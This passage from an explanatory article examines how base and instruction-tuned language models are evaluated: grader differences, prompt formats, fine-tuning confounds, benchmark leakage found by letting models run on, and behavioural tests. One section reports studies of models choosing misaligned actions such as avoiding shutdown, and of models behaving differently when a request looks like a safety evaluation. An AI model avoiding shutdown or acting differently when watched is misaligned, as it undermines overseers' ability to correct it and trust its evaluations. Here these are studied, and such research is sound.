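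Using the same prompt for both models can also be unfair. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did best with their chat template and a mathematical instruction, while Qwen2.5-Math does best with the bare question. An evaluator can try a few prompts on each model using a separate set of questions, then run the test once with each model's best prompt. Choosing prompts on the test questions would favour whichever model was tried with more prompts.

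### Base models against their tuned versions

The choice of grader can create a gap on its own. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their tuned versions. They drew 20 outputs per question and counted the question as solved if any of them was right. On MATH500 they used two graders, a standard rule-based one and Math-Verify:

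| Model | Standard grader, base | Standard grader, tuned | Math-Verify, base | Math-Verify, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | 73.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 | 95.2 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

The base version of Qwen3-14B leads the tuned version by 10.8 points with the standard grader, but by only 0.8 points, or four questions, with Math-Verify. The standard grader's result alone could suggest that tuning had damaged the model. The gap narrowed because Math-Verify accepted more of the tuned model's answers and fewer of the base model's. Neither grader is simply better. In examples that the team checked by hand, Math-Verify rejected a correct fraction because of the command that sets its size on the page, and both graders rejected "C" where the reference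 answer was "(C)".

Munjal and colleagues also report that base models beat tuned ones on GSM8K when the prompt has no demonstrations, by 90.8% to 58.2% for Llama 3 70B and 98.9% to 67.6% for Kimi K2. They suggest that tuned models depend on particular prompt patterns. But the two groups were tested differently. The tuned models had to write their answers in JSON, a strict data format. For the base models, a small language model extracted the first final answer and ignored any further questions and examples, so they weren't penalized for continuing past that answer.

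The sampling differed too. The method for base models forces each of the 20 outputs to begin with a different token. The tuned models were sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the outputs nearly identical. So the base models had 20 varied attempts at each question, while the tuned models had little more than one.

One result suggests a fault in the test. Without demonstrations, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, scored 84.8%, 17 points above the tuned Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. With eight demonstrations, the tuned Kimi K2 rose to 95.8%, within about 2 points of its base version. The large gaps between base and tuned versions are therefore poor evidence that tuning weakens reasoning.

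Tuned models can also lose points for wordy replies. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* that tuning encourages long, conversational replies, which are hard to parse when the task is to name a category or copy a phrase from a document. For example, an exact comparison with the answer "positive" fails if the model begins with a friendly sentence about the review.

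They tested 18 base models and their tuned versions on 21 sets of language tasks, with demonstrations. The base version scored higher in nine cases and lower in the other nine. Llama 2 70B fell from 64.8 to 60.9 with tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from 59.3 to 61.2. They also mixed the weights of each pair:

mixed weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights)

The mixture is the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. For 17 of the 18 pairs, at least one mixture beat both original models, usually by a point or two. But the best mixtures did worse than the fully tuned models at answering users' open-ended requests.

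Chattiness can explain only part of this. İrsoy and colleagues used likelihood scoring for some tasks, where there is no reply to parse, and when they scored a dataset in several ways, they kept the best result. Tuning may also have made the models forget some of what they had learned. Separate results for the generated answers, with a count of parse failures, would help tell these explanations apart.

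### Training on the test format

Base models also differ in how much practice they have had with the format of a test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. They chose November 2023 as a dividing line because developers had begun around then to describe adding instruction data or question-and-answer text to pre-training. They fitted this equation to the scores:

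accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the amount of computation used in pre-training, and c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same amount of computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks, because the older models gained far more from the fine-tuning. Some of the older models had started at chance level.

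To check this explanation, they used only older models and fine-tuned one copy of each. The tuned copies scored 8.6 points higher than the untuned ones on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models in the first comparison. Fine-tuning both groups further removed the lead.

The clearest evidence that format matters came from scoring the same questions in different formats, without any fine-tuning. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the text of the MMLU answers instead of the letters, the newer models' advantage fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. On ARC-Challenge, the newer models had almost no advantage when scored on answer text, but led by 12 points when the prompt listed the options with letters.

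The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because a model can learn mathematics, as well as a way of writing answers, from hundreds of thousands of practice problems. The 19-point difference may therefore partly or wholly reflect better mathematics. The team also ran the benchmark as Hugging Face's leaderboard did, so cutting off solutions at a colon may have lowered some of these scores too.

This practice distorts comparisons between families of models. Before all the models were given the same fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and EleutherAI's Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, the three families scored almost the same for a given amount of computation. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model anyway learns more from the comparison after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning every candidate takes more work than rewriting a prompt, but it may be worthwhile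 when the candidates are close, since even Luan and colleagues' improved prompt predicted the order of similar checkpoints poorly.

### Tests of values and conduct

The same fault affects tests of how a model behaves. A model that fails to answer an arithmetic question loses a point, but in a behavioral test a missing answer may count as caution, harm or a choice between two values, depending on the scoring.

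In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether text about AI systems in the training data affects a model's behaviour. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, varying only this text. Their test has 4,174 short scenarios, each with a safe action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. They asked about each scenario in eight ways, using four wordings with both orders of the options, and averaged the results.

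| Base model | Misaligned choices, questions with related training documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Reversing the options keeps a habit of choosing the first one from looking like a value. A model with only that habit would pick the misaligned action exactly half the time. But this also means that a score near 50% is ambiguous. Suppose a model responds to the content of a share u of the questions, chooses the misaligned action in a share p of those, and always takes the first option in the rest. Its score is then

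misaligned choices = u × p + (1 − u) / 2

A model could score 45% by answering every question and choosing badly in 45% of them, or by answering only a tenth of them and always choosing well. But a model can score 9% only if it answers at least 82% of the questions. The low score is therefore good evidence of a consistent preference for the safe option, while we can infer much less about the ordinary model from its 45%.

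Tice and colleagues reduced this problem by giving all four models a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions late in pre-training, to teach them the format. The same ambiguity arose in a personality test, where the team took the most probable of four letters as each model's answer. The model trained with little text about AI scored higher on traits such as psychopathy than the ordinary model. The team thinks it had probably not learned well how an AI system should behave, so its answers drifted towards chance. Its higher scores therefore don't show that it is more psychopathic.

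When models write free text, the length of their replies causes further trouble. In a pilot with 20 requests, some harmful and some harmless, Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the base and tuned versions of OLMo 3 7B. They presented each request as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or neutrally, and collected 840 replies from each model. The base model's replies averaged 433 tokens and the tuned model's 31. A language model sorted them into four classes, with these averages over the three presentations:

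| Class | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 29% | 54% |
| Continues the prompt with more instructions | 31% | 39% |
| Gives the harmful help requested | 22% | 6% |
| Off topic | 18% | 1% |

Nearly half of the base model's replies were off topic or continued the prompt, so they provide little evidence of how it would treat the request. Length also affects the comparison of harmful replies. To use an invented figure, if every 31 tokens had a 2% chance of containing something harmful, a 31-token reply would be harmful 2% of the time and a 433-token reply about 25% of the time, even with no difference in tendency. An evaluator should therefore compare passages of equal length.

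The tuned model's refusal count is also uncertain, because it includes empty outputs. On the requests that leaned towards harm, about 51% of the model's outputs were empty. The model may have learned in training to end its reply immediately when it meets a harmful request. Or it may have treated the prompt as a finished text, which would fit the 39% of replies that added instructions to the prompt. Burnat and Davidson say they cannot rule out an effect of the chat template.

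They also tried a second judge, Meta's Llama Guard, which labelled 45% of the empty outputs unsafe, apparently because of what the user had asked for. The researchers overrode those labels. Otherwise, Llama Guard would have counted many empty outputs as harmful while the first judge counted them as refusals.

Comparing the three presentations within one model is safer than comparing different models, because a single model formats its answers in partly the same way each time. The base model refused most often when the request seemed to come from a live user, and the tuned model refused most often when it seemed to be part of an evaluation. These results are worth following up but tentative, because there were only 20 requests and the tuned model's difference between those two presentations was not statistically significant. Burnat and Davidson say that the pilot does not support claims about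 deception or hidden goals.

Such results can support a claim about what a person using a particular prompt would receive, and the tuned OLMo model did give less harmful help in this test. Tice and colleagues changed only the training text and tested all the models the same way, so their results can support a claim about cause. But neither study shows that a base model has a worse character than its tuned version. The base model's harmful continuations may only reflect the kind of document the prompt resembles. To show that tuning changed how a model treats harmful requests, an evaluator would have to give each version a prompt it reliably answers, cut the replies to the same length and count the empty ones separately.

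## What the extra examples reveal about training data

Evaluators normally cut off whatever a base model writes after its answer, but this text can show what was in the training data. In the ticket example, the model made up an exercise about Anna's reading. Suppose it had instead reproduced another question from the benchmark's test set, word for word, with the correct answer. If that question was not in the prompt, it was almost certainly in the training data, and the model's score on it may reflect memory more than ability.

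Qin, Xie and colleagues deliberately let four base models run on to look for such questions (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026). One was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which Baidu released on November 5, 2026. Baidu offers the model as "a clean research baseline" for comparing training methods (*ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base*, 2026). At the launch, Baidu compared it with the other three models in the study and claimed the best results at its size, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西 (*280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA*, 2026).

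In one run on OpenBookQA, a benchmark of elementary science questions, ERNIE answered a question about a person saving for a holiday. It then wrote a question about where fog forms, one about what predators eat and one about an oak tree beside a pavement. All three are in the test set, in that order. Of the 15 extra questions in this output, 14 matched the test set exactly. The model copied the layout from the demonstrations, but the questions must have come from its training.

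In another run, ERNIE was given a task from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. It solved the task, then wrote out the next four with the benchmark's own solutions. The first of these four included the benchmark's misspelling "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base wrote out that same task with the same misspelling.

### The continuation probe

Qin and colleagues started with ordinary few-shot prompts with three to eight demonstrations. They removed all stop strings and set the software to ignore the end-of-text token, so only the length limit could end an output. The limit was 1,024 tokens for most benchmarks and ranged from 256 to 4,096. They used greedy decoding except on HumanEval and its variant HumanEval+, where they drew four outputs per task.

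A program then compared every question in the output, except the posed question and the demonstrations, with the test set of the same benchmark. A test question counted as leaked only if it appeared in full, with all its options or its passage, and with the reference answer. The program ignored capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. The options could be in any order, because the program compared the text of the chosen answer rather than its letter. For a programming task, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count.

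The result for each benchmark is a share of its test set:

leakage = different test questions reproduced / all test questions

This share is cumulative, since a question counts if it appears in any output. If an OpenBookQA question had 15 chances to appear, with only a 12% probability each time, it would appear at least once about 85% of the time. So a leakage of 85% does not mean that the model reproduces a question 85% of the times it could.

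These are the results on eight of the 20 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
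| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

Comparing models within a row is safer than comparing rows, because the settings varied between benchmarks but not between models. MBPP and MMLU had a limit of 256 tokens, which leaves room for only a few extra questions. MBPP+, which reuses tasks from MBPP, had a limit of 1,024. The longer limit probably explains much of why ERNIE wrote out 44.7% of the task descriptions in MBPP+, compared with 25.4% of those in MBPP.

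### False matches

WinoGrande is the exception in the table, because all four models have nearly the same leakage. The benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, and the model has to say who always gets the easier cases. The other sentence replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that sees one sentence of a pair in the prompt can write the other without having been trained on it. Qin and colleagues therefore do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage.

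DROP may have a milder version of the same problem. It has several questions about each passage, so the model can copy the passage from the prompt and add an obvious question, such as how many field goals a team scored. Each of the four models reproduced between 1.9% and 3.3% of DROP, and some of those matches could be lucky guesses.

Guessing can't explain the HumanEval and OpenBookQA results, because a model might guess one short question but not a long series of them with their options, answers and original order. The order also suggests that ERNIE's training data contained large parts of the test sets in sequence, not just scattered quotations.

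The probe's results are strong evidence that Baidu failed to keep these test sets out of its training data, but no evidence that it put them there to raise its scores. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a developer who collects code from the web may pick up copies without meaning to.

### A score without credit for leaked questions

To estimate how much the models' scores depend on leaked questions, Qin and colleagues ran the benchmarks again with normal stopping rules. They then marked every leaked question wrong, whatever the model had answered, and kept the number of questions the same:

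adjusted score = marks on questions not found to be leaked / all questions

The adjusted average is called the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first place to last. Four benchmarks (HumanEval, OpenBookQA, GSM8K and GPQA) account for about 14 of the 16.6 points lost. MiMo lost 5.0 points, mostly on HumanEval, while DeepSeek lost 1.5 and Tencent's Hy3 lost 1.3. WinoGrande accounts for about a third of DeepSeek's loss and about a third of Hy3's, because those doubtful matches still count as wrong in the adjusted average.

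The adjustment assumes that a model would have failed every leaked question if it had never seen it. That is far too harsh for easy questions. ERNIE's accuracy on the questions that the probe did not find leaked follows from the published figures:

| Benchmark | Ordinary score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on leaked questions | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
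| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86–87% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

On OpenBookQA, the probe did not find 73 of the 500 questions, and ERNIE answered 71 of those correctly. An adjusted score of 14.2% (71 of 500) would badly underestimate its ability, since random guessing among four options would score about 25%.

The GPQA results are stronger evidence that leaks raised ERNIE's score. ERNIE's accuracy was 26 points higher on the leaked questions than on the others. It scored 50% on the others, about the same as its three rivals scored on the whole test (48% to 51%), so its lead of about 8 points may come entirely from the leaked questions. But the leaked questions may also be easier. Comparing all four models on the 293 questions that ERNIE did not reproduce would help to settle this.

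We can also leave the leaked questions out of the total instead of marking them wrong. Dividing each adjusted score by the share of questions that remain, and then averaging over the benchmarks, gives approximately this:

| Base model | Ordinary average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 | 84 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80 |
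| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 | 78 |

ERNIE is back in first place, so its fall to last depends on giving no credit for leaked questions, just as the order of Models A and B depended on how the evaluator treated missing answers. But ERNIE's accuracy in the last column is also too high if it saw many of the remaining questions in training. Only six HumanEval tasks remain, so we learn almost nothing from ERNIE solving all of them. The leakage is well established, but we can't tell from either average where ERNIE would rank on questions it had never seen.

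### Leaks that the probe misses

The strict matching rule misses some questions that the model can reproduce. HumanEval+ has the same tasks as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced the task description for 98.8% of HumanEval+ tasks, but both the description and the matching solution for only 6.1%. Its adjusted score on HumanEval+ is therefore 78.7%, compared with 3.7% on HumanEval. When Qin and colleagues required only the question to match, ERNIE's average over all the benchmarks fell further, to 60.9.

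A model can also have memorised a question without writing it out. The probe may miss it if the training data had the questions in a different order, or if the model starts an unrelated web page after its answer, as the model with Baidu's training fault often did. The 0% for MATH-500 is also weak evidence of clean training data, because MATH-500 contains only 500 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH. A model that had memorised the full set in its original order would usually continue with a problem outside the 500, and the program would not count it. Qin and colleagues warn that zero leakage does not prove the training data clean.

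Another method checks each question directly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the beginning of a problem and counted how often they wrote the rest exactly. As a control, they used a version of LiveMathBench that was newer than the models:

| Share of the problem in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench |
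|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65.8% | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 54.6% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 40% | 39.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

With 80% of the problem in the prompt, Qwen finished 5% of problems that it can't have seen, so some matches at that length are guesses. With 40% of the problem in the prompt, guessing is a poor explanation for Qwen's 39.2% match rate. Except in cases like WinoGrande, the continuation probe avoids this difficulty because its prompt contains no part of the question being tested. But it finds only the questions that a model happens to write, so an evaluator who gets a zero from it can use partial questions as a second check.

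Leakage also matters to researchers who use a base model to compare training methods, as Baidu suggests for ERNIE. The dispute over *Spurious Rewards* was about gains on MATH-500 from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. When Wu and colleagues repeated that kind of training on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily, but random ones gave no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall MATH-500 problems. A low baseline could also explain part of the original gain. Even so, researchers training ERNIE would be wise not to measure progress on GSM8K or HumanEval.

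### Running the probe separately

By early December 2026, neither Baidu nor Xiaomi appeared to have replied publicly to the findings, and no other group appeared to have repeated the test. Other laboratories could repeat it, because the four models' weights and the team's code are public. Adding a benchmark newer than all the models, like the one Wu and colleagues used, would help measure how often the program finds a match by accident.

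An ordinary test can't provide this evidence, because a good stop string ends the output before the first extra question, and likelihood scoring generates no text. An evaluator therefore needs a second run without stop strings, and should keep its outputs out of the benchmark score. If a full run is too expensive, a small trial is still worthwhile, since a single output from ERNIE revealed 14 leaked questions.
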